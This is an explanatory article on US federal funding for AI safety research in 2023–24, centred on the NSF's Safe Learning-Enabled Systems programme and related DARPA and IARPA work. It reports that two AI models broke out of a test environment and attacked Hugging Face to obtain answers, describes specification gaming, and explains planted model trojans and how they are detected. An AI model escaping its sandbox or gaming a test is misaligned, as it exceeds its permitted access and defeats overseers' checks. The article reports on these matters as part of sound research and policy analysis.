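# US federal research grants for AI safety outside the AI Safety Institute, 2023–24

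## The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme and how it worked

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) was a US National Science Foundation (NSF) grant programme for research on guaranteeing the safety of systems that contain machine learning, such as self-driving cars and chatbots. It took applications in two rounds, in 2023 and 2024, and had a planned budget of $20 million. The NSF ran it with two linked charitable funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. People disagreed about whether a programme of that size could matter much when the federal government was spending roughly $3 billion a year on AI research. Much of the dispute is about what the NSF was funding and whose money it was using.

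The US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2023 inside the federal standards agency NIST, was a separate body with its own budget, and its staff tested AI models. Under SLES, the NSF paid outside researchers to develop methods that others might one day use for such tests, but did no testing itself.

### How the NSF awards a grant

The NSF, founded in 1950, is an independent federal agency that runs no laboratories of its own. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the document that opened the programme, the agency provides about a quarter of all federal support for basic research at universities. In the 2024 fiscal year, Congress gave the NSF about $9.06 billion, and the agency evaluated 40,000 proposals and made 11,000 competitive awards.

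A competition starts with a solicitation, which is a public notice that sets out the subject, the rules and the money available. A university then submits a proposal on behalf of a researcher, whom the NSF calls the principal investigator. An NSF programme officer sends the proposal to outside experts, usually between three and ten, who rate it on "intellectual merit" (its potential to advance knowledge) and "broader impacts" (its potential to benefit society). The programme officer weighs these advisory ratings and makes a recommendation to a division director, who accepts or declines it. A grants office then checks the budget and issues the award, and only that office can commit the government's money. The NSF tries to answer applicants within six months.

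The federal fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the year in which it ends, so FY2023 ended on 30 September 2023. The NSF planned to make its SLES awards as "standard grants", which commit the whole sum at the start. With a continuing grant, the alternative, the NSF promises support for an initial period, usually a year, and intends to add more if money and results allow. Ten million dollars "in FY2023" is therefore the amount the NSF committed that year for three or four years of work. Laboratories spent it much more slowly, so it is not directly comparable with figures for annual spending.

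### The call for proposals

The NSF posted the solicitation (NSF 23-562) on 27 February 2023, about three months after the release of ChatGPT. The deadlines for proposals were 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. Subject to the availability of funds, the NSF planned to commit $10 million in each of FY2023 and FY2024, with about nine awards each year.

The programme offered Foundation grants of up to $800,000 in total over up to three years, and Synergy grants of between $800,001 and $1.5 million over up to four. The NSF expected to make at most five Foundation and four Synergy awards per deadline, which would total $10 million at their maximum sizes. Synergy proposals also had to include plans for experiments on an actual learning-enabled system (a system with machine-learning components), or the NSF would return them without review.

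Only US universities and non-profit research organisations could apply, which excluded the companies that build the largest models. No researcher could join more than one proposal per deadline or hold a leading role in more than two awards over the life of the programme. Because there were so few grants, the limit on leading roles kept a handful of strong groups from taking most of them.

The NSF's argument for the programme began with how engineers normally test machine learning. They hold back a fixed set of examples, run the trained model on each one and count the errors. The NSF objected that this gives "only limited assurance" once a system meets conditions without precedent. By standard statistics, if a model makes no errors on 10,000 test examples, its developers can be 95 per cent confident only that its true error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A car that makes 3,000 decisions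 an hour could err almost once an hour and still have a small chance of a perfect test score. Even that bound holds only if the car meets the same mix of situations on the road as in the test set, so testing a model on dry roads does not show how often it will err on black ice.

The NSF conceded that proving a system safe on every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible". Instead, it wanted researchers to generate test conditions systematically, from a realistic but somewhat pessimistic picture of the operating environment, and establish their guarantees against those. Because nobody can list every hazard in advance, researchers would also develop ways to monitor a system while it was in use. The NSF added that safety might in some cases require interpretability research, which tries to work out from a model's internal workings how it reaches its outputs, to find behaviour that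 external testing could not reveal.

Michael Littman, who directed the NSF division responsible for much of its AI research, told Federal News Network that the programme's aim was software that stays safe as it adapts to new data. He compared this to the design of bridges and aeroplanes, which allows for metal fatigue, but he also wanted software to improve as data accumulates, instead of drifting.

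The solicitation covered "silent failures" as well as wrong predictions and crashes. One silent failure is a model reporting high confidence about inputs unlike anything in its training data. Another is "competently achieving unintended objectives". Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot to minimise the dirt that its camera picks up, and the robot learns to face the wall. It has met the stated objective and left the floor dirty. A crash log would not record the failure, and an accuracy score would look excellent if it measured the same flawed objective. Making the robot more capable would only make it better at avoiding the sight of dirt. The solicitation's phrase describes, in ordinary engineering language, one of the central concerns of AI safety research. Researchers call it specification gaming, or goal misgeneralisation when the system has picked up a different goal from the one its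 training was supposed to instil.

### What applicants had to supply

An applicant had fifteen pages to describe the project, with four compulsory sections headed Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation. If one was missing, the NSF sent the proposal back without review. Under those headings the applicant had to identify the machine-learning parts of the system and justify their use, and then supply four things:

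- a notion of end-to-end safety, stated in plain English but precise enough to check, and a reason why it was critical to the system;
- the assumptions about the environment under which that safety would hold;
- an automated, semi-automated or interactive technique for establishing how far the system really had the property;
- a plan to validate the technique through rigorous simulation, prototyping and work with actual systems, which could be small-scale ones.

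"End-to-end" means that the property belongs to the whole system. Whether a car avoids hitting pedestrians is an end-to-end property, because it depends on the brakes and planning software as well as on how accurately the camera software recognises pedestrians. For an applicant who took the mathematical route, the requirements amounted to showing that in every environment within a set *E*, the system satisfies the safety condition *S* with probability at least 1 − δ. The applicant had to define *S*, acknowledge what *E* left out, offer a way to bound the error δ, and check the bound in practice. The NSF also accepted empirical notions of safety, so a formal proof was not compulsory, but an applicant without one still had to supply rigorous evidence.

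One example from a Synergy project is a kitchen robot at the University of Pennsylvania. According to *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, from the university's ASSET Center for trustworthy AI, the team planned to use visual examples to define conditions such as not spilling water, have the robot monitor its own work, and use a mock kitchen to stage situations likely to make it fail.

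The NSF also excluded projects that applied existing machine learning without attention to safety, and research on securing systems against adversaries. It did not accept safety as a mere by-product of better performance, such as higher accuracy on standard tasks. This last rule was sensible, because almost any improvement to a model makes it fail less often at something, and a good deal of ordinary machine-learning research could otherwise have qualified by being relabelled as safety research.

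The NSF set a demanding test for the programme's success. Developers of future systems should be able to explain informally why a system is safe to deploy in unpredictable surroundings, and then support that explanation with rigorous evidence that the system meets a precise specification. The field was still some way from this in February 2025, when Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania brought the programme's grant-holders together with other researchers. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes serious problems in scaling formal verification, the family of methods that gives mathematical guarantees. Testing and simulation scale better but give no formal guarantee.

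### The partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, advised it on where to give. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF for SLES and classed the grant under its work on potential risks from advanced AI. The NSF would "regrant" the money to research projects.

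The NSF ran the peer review and decided which proposals to fund. Staff of the two funders could observe the review and read the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviewers' comments with the names removed. After the awards, the NSF would share information from the researchers' annual and final reports with the funders. The funders' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support.

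If Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures shaped the research, they probably did so through the solicitation, before anyone applied. Their logos appeared on it beside the NSF's, and the NSF described the programme as building on the "joint goals" of the three organisations. It is unclear how much of the text came from the two philanthropies.

It is also unclear whether their $5 million was part of the $20 million or additional to it, since neither the NSF's solicitation nor Open Philanthropy's description of its grant specifies this. If it was included, the federal government contributed $15 million and charity the remaining quarter; otherwise, SLES had $25 million to award.

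The first reading looks more likely. The NSF wrote that $20 million "total" would go into proposals submitted under the solicitation, which most naturally means all the money, whatever its origin. The size of the first round is weaker evidence for this reading. An extra $5 million, split evenly, would have raised each round to $12.5 million, but the first came to $10.9 million. The NSF's suggested wording for researchers' acknowledgements, that the funders support the work "in part", fits either reading.

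The NSF may not have spread the charitable money evenly across projects. The abstract of one first-round award, Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, includes a statement that a partnership between the NSF and Open Philanthropy supports the research. The abstract of a second-round Georgia Tech award, listed as *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* on CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled physical systems, has no such statement there. Two abstracts are weak evidence, though, and the missing statement may be an oversight.

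### The two rounds of awards

On 31 October 2023 the NSF announced the first round of 11 projects, totalling $10.9 million. This was two projects and $0.9 million more than it had planned. The money went to 15 institutions, since six of the projects involved more than one. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then the NSF's director, presented the awards as a message to AI researchers that the agency considered safety "paramount". The NSF had planned to fund the round from its FY2023 budget, although FY2024 had begun a month before the announcement. Some of the teams had started work at the beginning of October.

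When several universities collaborate on a project, the NSF often makes a separate award to each. For example, Arizona State University has its own $750,000 award, half the maximum for a Synergy project, for *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*, a first-round project that also involved the University of Michigan and Ohio State University. A search of the NSF's award database for titles beginning with "SLES", the prefix the rules required for every proposal, can therefore return more awards than there were projects.

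The NSF does not seem to have published a matching list or total for the second round, but other evidence confirms at least four projects. Momotaz Begum's project at the University of New Hampshire runs from September 2024 to August 2028, according to *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* (Begum, 2025). The university's record lists the grant at $1,499,417, which is $583 below the Synergy ceiling. Daniel Brown of the University of Utah lists a grant of $439,425 for 2024 to 2027. CPS-VO lists one award at Purdue University and the one at Georgia Tech, both running from October 2024 to September 2027, but does not give the amounts.

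Five more second-round projects are likely. The agenda for the February 2025 meeting, ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, lists 21 short talks by SLES investigators, nine of which match no project on the first-round list. Four of the nine are from the confirmed second-round projects, and the other five are by researchers at Illinois (two), Southern California, Oregon State and Ohio State. Talk titles do not always follow grant titles, so one or two of those five could belong to first-round projects. The count could just as easily be too low, because a second-round project may have had no talk at the meeting, as happened with Princeton's first-round project.

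The NSF had also planned nine awards for the year. If it kept to its budget too, the second round came to about $10 million and the two rounds together to about $21 million. Only the first round's $10.9 million and the $1.94 million that New Hampshire and Utah received in the second are documented, and the rest is an estimate.

NSF has since archived the solicitation and the programme's page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. No third deadline followed the one in January 2024. NSF had not promised one in the solicitation, although the report on the 2025 workshop refers to the "first two iterations" of the call, which suggests there might be more. Archiving closes a programme to new applicants but does not cancel existing grants, the longest of which, at New Hampshire, is due to end in August 2028.

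## The case that the sums were too small

SLES paid out about $10 million a year, and several groups thought that federal spending on AI safety at this level was far too low. The comparison closest to SLES came from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. Its paper *Trust Issues* put NSF spending on programmes dedicated to trustworthy AI at around $20 million a year, about 2.5 per cent of the nearly $800 million a year that the NSF spent on AI research. "Trustworthy AI" is the government's umbrella term for AI that is safe, robust, explainable, private and fair, so the $20 million covers more than SLES, including a programme on fairness and a new research institute. The Federation wanted the NSF to expand such programmes into "a significant fraction of its overall AI budget".

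Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern machine learning, joined their co-authors in asking large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, was circulated in October 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024. It cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety.

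The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI* (2024) that American investment in safety "simply doesn't match its investment in advancement". It was criticizing the funding of the US AI Safety Institute, not research grants. By its count, the institute had at most $10 million, the same figure as one year of SLES and less than its counterparts in Britain, the EU, Canada and Singapore had. Some years earlier, the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, asked for more federal research money to go into making AI systems robust. Its *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* called them brittle at the edges of their competence.

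The best argument for a much larger sum is that no single company has much reason to fund safety research that may take years. A company that sells AI gains from making it more capable, and its competitors push it to do so quickly. A method for showing that a system is safe helps every company, including those competitors. Funding such research is a public funder's job, and if the funder puts 99 per cent of its AI money into other things, the research will remain underfunded.

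### What the official count includes

The "roughly $3 billion" comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme, or NITRD, which coordinates computing research across federal agencies and reports on it to Congress. Agencies sort their research into twelve categories, one of which is AI. "Core AI" is the work in that category, which is mainly about AI, such as general methods for machine vision. The "AI crosscut" is AI work within projects filed under other categories, such as robotics.

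In FY2023, core AI came to $1,914.2 million and the crosscut to $1,207.7 million, for a total of $3,121.9 million. The enacted FY2024 budget included $1,789.0 million for core AI in a total of $2,977.5 million. Supplemental funding, which Congress votes outside the regular budget, added $84.7 million in FY2023 and $35.7 million in FY2024. These are amounts agencies had authority to commit, whether or not anyone spent the money that year. The NSF's $10 million was also a commitment, so the figures are comparable in that respect.

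NITRD describes the count on its website as "nondefense", but its own tables include defense spending. Its FY2025 budget supplement lists $334.9 million in FY2023 for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and another $316.0 million for the armed services and other parts of the Defense Department, which together make about $651 million, or a fifth of the total. The tables have no rows for the National Security Agency or for IARPA, the research agency of the intelligence services, so the true federal figure is probably higher.

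### Working out the shares

SLES's $10 million was about 0.3 per cent of $3,121.9 million, about 0.5 per cent of core AI, and 1.25 per cent of the Federation's $800 million for the NSF. (NITRD's own figure for the NSF is $773.0 million, or $797.5 million with the supplement.) A third of core AI would have been about $638 million, or 64 times what SLES had. At the first round's average of about $1 million a project, that would have funded about 640 projects in a single year.

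The federal contribution may have been smaller. If the $5 million from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was part of the planned $20 million rather than an addition to it, which seems likely, the federal government contributed $15 million over two years, or $7.5 million a year. Every share would then fall by a quarter, to 0.24 per cent of the total and 0.94 per cent of the $800 million.

The total is a poor measure, though, because much of it pays for AI as a tool. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, account for $1,071.9 million, more than a third of the total. Most of that is crosscut. The AI component of a hospital study that uses machine learning to sort brain scans would belong in the count, but few people would expect a third of that money to go to AI safety. Core AI is a better measure, but it has some of the same problem. In explaining why the NIH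 wanted more core AI money for FY2025, NITRD mentions programmes on Alzheimer's disease and dementia.

The table gives the shares for several possible yardsticks, using NITRD's figures for FY2023 without the supplement.

| Yardstick | Amount ($ million) | Share if SLES cost $10 million a year | Share if the federal part was $7.5 million | One third of the amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
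| All federal AI research | 3,121.9 | 0.32% | 0.24% | 1,041 |
| The same, without the Defense Department | 2,471.0 | 0.40% | 0.30% | 824 |
| The same, with defence but without the NIH | 2,050.0 | 0.49% | 0.37% | 683 |
| Core AI, all agencies | 1,914.2 | 0.52% | 0.39% | 638 |
| All NSF AI research | 773.0 | 1.29% | 0.97% | 258 |
| NSF core AI | 537.7 | 1.86% | 1.39% | 179 |

SLES's share varies by a factor of about six depending on the yardstick, but it is below 2 per cent on even the most favourable one. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors gave no calculation for their demand for a third, but even a tenth of core AI spending would have been $191 million a year.

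The critics' case is weaker on the amount spent on safety. NITRD's definition of AI research includes work on safety, security and ethical implications, but its tables don't list spending on these separately. The $1.9 billion therefore already includes some safety research, and the 0.5 per cent is the share of one programme, SLES. In its own sample of NSF grants, the Federation found considerably more trustworthy-AI research than the dedicated programmes account for. The demand for a third also covered "ethical use", which includes work on fairness and privacy that SLES was never meant to fund. These percentages show that SLES was small, but not how much the government spent on safety.

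### The cut of 2024

It is also unclear how far the NSF was to blame. While the FY2024 budget was being drafted, both the House and the Senate proposed significant increases for AI research at the NSF and other science agencies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking AI Provisions in FY 2024 Appropriations Bills*. In the final budget, however, the NSF's funding for AI research fell by $170 million, or 22 per cent, from $773.0 million to $602.6 million, according to NITRD. The federal total fell by only $144 million, because funding for AI research at the other agencies grew slightly.

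In that year the NSF ran a second round of SLES, probably about the same size as the first. Giving safety a third of its AI money would have required about $200 million. Some existing grants would have counted towards that, but the rest would have come out of other researchers' projects while the budget was shrinking. This is a reasonable defence of the NSF but a weaker one of Congress, which could have voted for the increase it had been considering.

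The cut also shows a weakness in arguing from shares. If SLES received $10 million in both years, its share of the NSF's AI research funding rose from 1.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent, even though it paid for no more safety research.

A different reply is that federal AI money was modest beside what companies were investing, so dividing it differently could not have changed much. The Federation of American Scientists agreed that private investment had outstripped public investment, but concluded that agencies could still add something by funding research that companies neglect and academics can usefully do. That seems right to the extent that another $100 million would have been hard to notice in the race to build more capable models but would have been ten times the annual budget of SLES.

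### Later proposals for larger programmes

Calls for more funding continued after SLES stopped taking applications, and the amounts requested grew. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, which predates the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, makes the most cautious request. It argues that agencies could move 5 to 10 per cent of their existing AI research funds into security and assurance (methods for checking that a system is reliable). That would be roughly $150 million to $300 million a year, based on the FY2024 total. The memo also proposes a fellowship, with its own small grants, costing about $40 million a year.

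The memo concedes part of the case against public funding. Companies will fix a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a car that crashes, because customers complain and courts award damages. But the memo predicts that they will neglect problems no one firm is clearly responsible for. If many AI agents from different firms interact and something goes wrong, for instance, it may be unclear who is liable, so no firm has a strong reason to study the danger beforehand. On this view, the government should fund particular kinds of safety research rather than set aside a flat percentage for "safety".

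Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, asks for $1.5 billion over five years, or $300 million a year, about 30 times SLES. The New Lines Institute report starts from a complaint that the NSF had also made in its call for proposals, that machine learning comes without guarantees of performance. For Carchidi, a guarantee means that the system's outputs are accurate for the intended use and that the same input gives the same output each time, neither of which is ensured by better scores on standard tests.

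Carchidi attributes the lack of guarantees partly to how generative AI was developed, an argument borrowed from the defence analyst Mary Cummings. The Pentagon grades new technology on a nine-step scale, from basic research (steps 1 to 3) through testing in increasingly realistic conditions (4 to 6) to use in working systems (7 to 9). Drones had some 30 years of military research and development, whereas generative AI had none and went from the laboratory to the public, largely skipping the middle steps.

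However, Carchidi wants the $1.5 billion to go to one approach, "neuro-symbolic" AI, for uses where a failure could injure people. This approach combines neural networks with older methods based on explicit rules and logic. A reader who accepts Carchidi's account of the problem could still doubt that neuro-symbolic AI would solve it, or prefer to spend the money on understanding the language models that people already use. SLES let applicants choose their methods. Carchidi also wants the NSF to set up an institute for one application of neuro-symbolic AI, at $80 million to $100 million over five years, which is more per year than SLES cost.

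In 2026, researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, used break-even analysis to examine whether a major national investment in research on AI trustworthiness could be justified. They tried a range of assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to a summary posted on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026). Break-even analysis calculates how well the research would have to work to be worth the money, which avoids having to predict how well it will work. If a programme costs *C* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* by Δ*p*, it breaks even when Δ*p* × *L* = *C*. For illustration, a $10 billion programme aimed at preventing a $1 trillion disaster has to make that disaster one percentage point less likely to break even. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the programme has to reduce its probability by ten points, a much less plausible reduction.

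This argument works well against someone who thinks the sums are absurd, but it does less to settle how large a programme should be. By the same arithmetic, the $20 million for SLES breaks even if it lowers the probability of the trillion-dollar disaster by one in 50,000. A small programme passes this test easily. A large one might too, but it could still waste most of its second $5 billion. The right budget depends on how much each additional dollar achieves, and that depends on whether there are enough good researchers and projects to fund.

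Another RAND paper, Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), gives a reason to expect expensive accidents. It applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Under this theory, small failures in a complicated system whose parts depend closely on one another combine in unforeseen ways, and some accidents will happen whatever the precautions. Jackson concludes that countries should aim for the largest benefit from AI after subtracting the cost of accidents. But Jackson puts more weight on how people deploy AI and recover from its failures than on how developers build the models. Someone persuaded by this might spend the next $100 million on backup systems and emergency planning rather than research grants. Gifts from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, the funders behind SLES, helped to pay for Jackson's work, although RAND says that its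 donors have no influence over findings.

Members of Congress sought more money through the Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act, which they introduced in December 2025. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took up the bill after an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. During a test of their hacking skills, two of the company's models had broken out of their closed environment and attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face to get the answers. The incident was a clear example of what the NSF had called "competently achieving unintended objectives" three years earlier.

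Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* makes the familiar argument that companies will underfund AI safety research, and adds that charities have tried to fill the gap but lack the scale. In response to the worry that federal money would merely replace company spending, it says that NIH funding led to more biotechnology patents without driving out private investment. The comparison is limited because companies can patent and sell drugs, whereas the case for publicly funding safety research is that its methods are hard to profit from. Federal grants are therefore less likely to displace company money in this field, but also less likely to attract it.

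The group calls the Act a first step and separately asks Congress to appropriate the money that new programmes would need. By then the bill was more than seven months old, and Congress had not passed it.

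## The case that safety research was larger than one programme

Federal officials described AI safety as work for many agencies, with SLES as one part of it. If they were right, dividing the SLES budget by $3 billion shows how small one programme was but reveals little about the whole effort. The fullest version of their case is the *2020–2024 Progress Report*, published in July 2024 by the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates research across agencies.

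The council's report grouped federal AI research under nine strategies, one of which was "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems". Eleven of the 21 agencies in its table, including NASA, the Department of Energy and the Department of Veterans Affairs, did some work under that heading. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) programme takes up one paragraph of the report. The council left out classified work and some smaller projects, so the full list of projects was longer.

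Officials sometimes made much broader claims. The council wrote that the growth of all federal AI research spending since FY2018 reflected a "commitment to advancing safe, trustworthy, transparent, and fair AI", and NITRD described a requested $1.8 billion rise in spending on all computing research in similar terms. This spending can't all be counted as safety research. The council's own examples of AI research include Census Bureau software that spots new housing in satellite images, and a bigger budget for that does not make AI safer. The more serious case rests on particular programmes.

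### Military and intelligence programmes

The programme most similar to SLES was Assured Autonomy, run by the Pentagon's DARPA. DARPA (2019) described its aim in a budget request as guaranteeing the safety of "learning-enabled autonomous systems" in uncertain environments, which is nearly the wording the NSF used four years later. Existing verification methods worked only for systems that did not learn and operated in well-understood surroundings. DARPA's researchers combined mathematical verification with simulation, and built monitors to detect when conditions had drifted away from the training data. They also worked on software that could generate and re-evaluate an "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The programme was larger than SLES in any of the years from FY2018 to FY2020, receiving $15.7 million in the first and $17.5 million in the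 second, with $25.6 million requested for the third.

DARPA (2020) reported progress on air, land and underwater test platforms, with Boeing, Northrop Grumman and an Army vehicle centre leading the evaluations. In 2024 the council highlighted one result, a system that warns a landing aircraft of objects on or near the runway. In eight test flights in commercial airspace, the system gave no false alarms and missed no objects.

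That is a demonstration on real aircraft, which few academic grants produce, but it is weak evidence of reliability. If each flight counts as one trial, eight successes out of eight are compatible with an error on as many as 31 per cent of flights, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The bound would be tighter if each flight included many separate chances for error, but the council did not give that number. However, the assurance in DARPA's programme was supposed to come mainly from analysing the design, with the flights as a check.

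DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) dealt with inputs designed to fool a model. Matt Turek, a deputy director of a DARPA office, gave the example of a sticker that makes image-recognition software mistake a tank for a school bus. Most defences worked only against the particular attack their designers had in mind, and DARPA wanted ones that would work against broad categories of attack. The products DARPA lists for GARD are mostly tools for other researchers: a virtual testbed for comparing defences, a software toolbox, a dataset for studying physical "patch" attacks like the sticker, and a set of sample defences to practise on.

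The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in FY2024 and nothing for FY2025 because the programme was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA passed some of the programme's tools to the office responsible for spreading AI across the military. Turek called the defences state of the art but did not say how often they stop an attack.

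On the intelligence side, IARPA started Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) to find hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that classifies people as soldiers or civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The trigger has to be rare in normal use so that the model passes ordinary tests and avoids suspicion.

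IARPA announced the TrojAI programme in 2019, started work in 2020 and extended it in 2022. NIST ran a public competition for it, in which teams tried to tell clean models from sabotaged ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. In weight analysis, the investigator looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model. This is fast and works best on small models when there are others to compare them with, but in large models the traces of a trojan are too faint. In trigger inversion, the investigator searches for an input pattern that would set off the bad behaviour. This takes far more computing power and was arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew.

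The teams also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to identify cows by the grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Some of the detection methods therefore help to find both sabotage and ordinary safety flaws, which supports the officials' habit of treating safety and security together. Removing a trojan proved harder than finding one. The teams could weaken trojans, but they could not be sure that a repaired model was clean, and the repairs sometimes damaged its normal performance.

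Because NITRD's count leaves IARPA out, none of the spending on TrojAI appears in the $3 billion.

Another DARPA programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, is the best match for SLES in size and timing, and it takes the approach that Carchidi favours. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) cites Pentagon documents that put the programme's budget at $9.6 million in FY2023 and $14 million in FY2024. The total is $23.6 million, compared with the $20 million that the NSF planned to commit to SLES over the same two years.

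### Other civilian research

In May 2023, the NSF and NIST also gave $20 million to start the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which the University of Maryland runs with George Washington, Morgan State and Cornell universities. The award equalled the planned budget of SLES, but the institute's subject is much wider. In its second round of small grants, TRAILS divided $685,000 among five projects. One team planned to make self-driving cars handle varied traffic better, which could have been an SLES proposal. The others planned to study how people interpret false health information from chatbots, how social media platforms spread news in a disaster, how AI might improve the teaching of subjects such as music and physical education, and how university teams should build tools with language models.

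TRAILS belongs to a network of 25 federally funded AI institutes. Others in the network study farming, online education for adults and care for older people. The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) puts federal spending on the institutes at $118.5 million in 2023 and $69 million in 2024. The law behind the network requires institutes to address the safety implications of AI, among other things, so an official could count part of every institute's budget as safety research, though nobody knows how large a part.

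The National Deep Inference Fabric is closer to what AI safety researchers usually ask for. The NSF awarded Northeastern University $9 million to build it. Large language models often have more than 100 billion parameters, too many for most university laboratories to run, and a researcher who uses one through a company's website sees only its answers. The Fabric runs large open models on shared computers and lets researchers see the computations inside them, so universities can do interpretability experiments they could not otherwise attempt. The NSF's programme director, Eleni Miltsakaki, said it would help researchers explore what makes such models safe and secure. The NSF also expected it to be useful in medicine, neuroscience and the humanities, so not every experiment on it will be about safety.

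Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC), one of the NSF's largest programmes, is the hardest to count. The council acknowledged that SaTC was "not an AI-specific program" but listed it under safety because it supports work ranging from detecting deepfakes to reducing false statements by language models. The council gave no figure for the AI part.

Excluding SaTC and TrojAI, the sums for 2023 and 2024 come to about $63 million: $23.6 million for DARPA's neuro-symbolic programme, $10 million for GARD, $20 million for TRAILS and $9 million for the Fabric. The total is crude because it mixes annual budgets, a budget request and multi-year awards. It is still three times the planned budget of SLES, which supports the officials' basic point, but it is only about 1 per cent of two years of federal AI research spending.

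### The Federation's sample of NSF grants

Adding up named programmes misses any safety research that the NSF paid for through its ordinary grants. The Federation of American Scientists tried to measure that research in *Trust Issues*, which also criticised the size of the dedicated programmes.

Its researchers searched the NSF's award database for grants made from FY2018 to FY2022 by the computing directorate, which funds most of the agency's AI research. They used broad search terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", which returned about 1,000 grants a year. They drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts of all 500, and sorted them by hand. Four categories counted as trustworthy AI: robustness and safety, interpretability, fairness, and privacy. The other categories covered research to make AI more capable, research applying it to another field, and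 grants that turned out not to be about AI.

By this method, 10 to 15 per cent of the directorate's AI money each year went to projects mainly about trustworthy AI. Robustness and safety received about 6 per cent, and interpretability and fairness about 2 per cent each. Counting projects with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim raised the total to roughly 18 per cent. The paper found no overall trend over the five years, though privacy research grew from almost nothing to 5 or 6 per cent (the summary and findings differ slightly).

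The Federation rightly warned readers to treat these numbers cautiously. The search was so broad that the sample included many grants unrelated to AI, which the researchers then discarded. If that left 50 AI grants in a given year, 2 per cent would be a single grant of average size. Even if all 100 grants sampled that year had been about AI and equally large, a finding of 6 per cent would be compatible with a true share of about 2 to 13 per cent. Pooling the five years narrows this range to between 4 and 8 per cent at best. With samples this small, the lack of a visible trend is poor evidence that nothing changed.

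Sorting the grants also took a lot of judgement. The Federation's example of a robustness project is finding training data that makes an image-recognition model learn reliable patterns instead of accidental ones. That may well make the model safer, but it is also a normal way to make it more accurate. The NSF refused to accept safety as a by-product of accuracy when it judged SLES proposals, so some of the 6 per cent might have failed that test. But a title and abstract can also leave out safety work that the full proposal describes.

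The NSF spent roughly $800 million a year on AI research. Six per cent of that is $48 million, almost five times what SLES committed in a year. The table shows the same calculation for the Federation's other percentages.

| What counts as safety research | Share of the computing directorate's AI money, FY2018–22 | The same share of $800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Any project at least partly about trustworthy AI | about 18% | $144 million |
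| Projects mainly about trustworthy AI | 10–15% | $80–120 million |
| Robustness and safety only | about 6% | $48 million |
| Interpretability only | about 2% | $16 million |

These amounts are rough. The percentages describe one directorate, while the $800 million covers the whole NSF, including biologists and physicists who are more likely to use AI than to study its failures. The NSF's core AI spending of $537.7 million in FY2023 may be a better base, and 6 per cent of that is $32 million. The sample also ends in September 2022, five months before the NSF opened SLES to applicants, so SLES money would add to the estimate unless the programme drew researchers away from other NSF grants.

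The officials' argument still holds under the pessimistic assumptions. Four per cent of the smaller base is over $21 million, twice the annual funding for SLES, so the NSF was very probably spending more on safety outside the programme than inside it.

This falls short of the third of AI research budgets that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors called for. Their third included ethical use, so the fair comparison is with the broadest row of the table, where the NSF's figure was 18 per cent, a little more than half of that share.

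### What counts as safety research

The estimates in the table depend heavily on the definition used. Narrowing it from any connection with trustworthy AI to robustness and safety cuts the estimate by two-thirds, even without restricting which kinds of AI the research covers.

The council's definition was looser still. Its safety chapter includes a DARPA model that detects manipulated video with an average precision of nearly 90 per cent, Energy Department work on training AI without exposing private data, and a public consultation on AI audits that drew 1,476 comments. Deepfake detection is worthwhile because it protects people from what others do with AI, but it does not make an AI system less likely to fail. The consultation was not research. The council gave no dollar figure for the safety chapter or for any programme in it, so readers cannot subtract these items from a total.

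It also put relevant work in other chapters, with GARD under datasets and TRAILS under ethics. A total for the safety chapter would therefore have overcounted in some places and undercounted in others.

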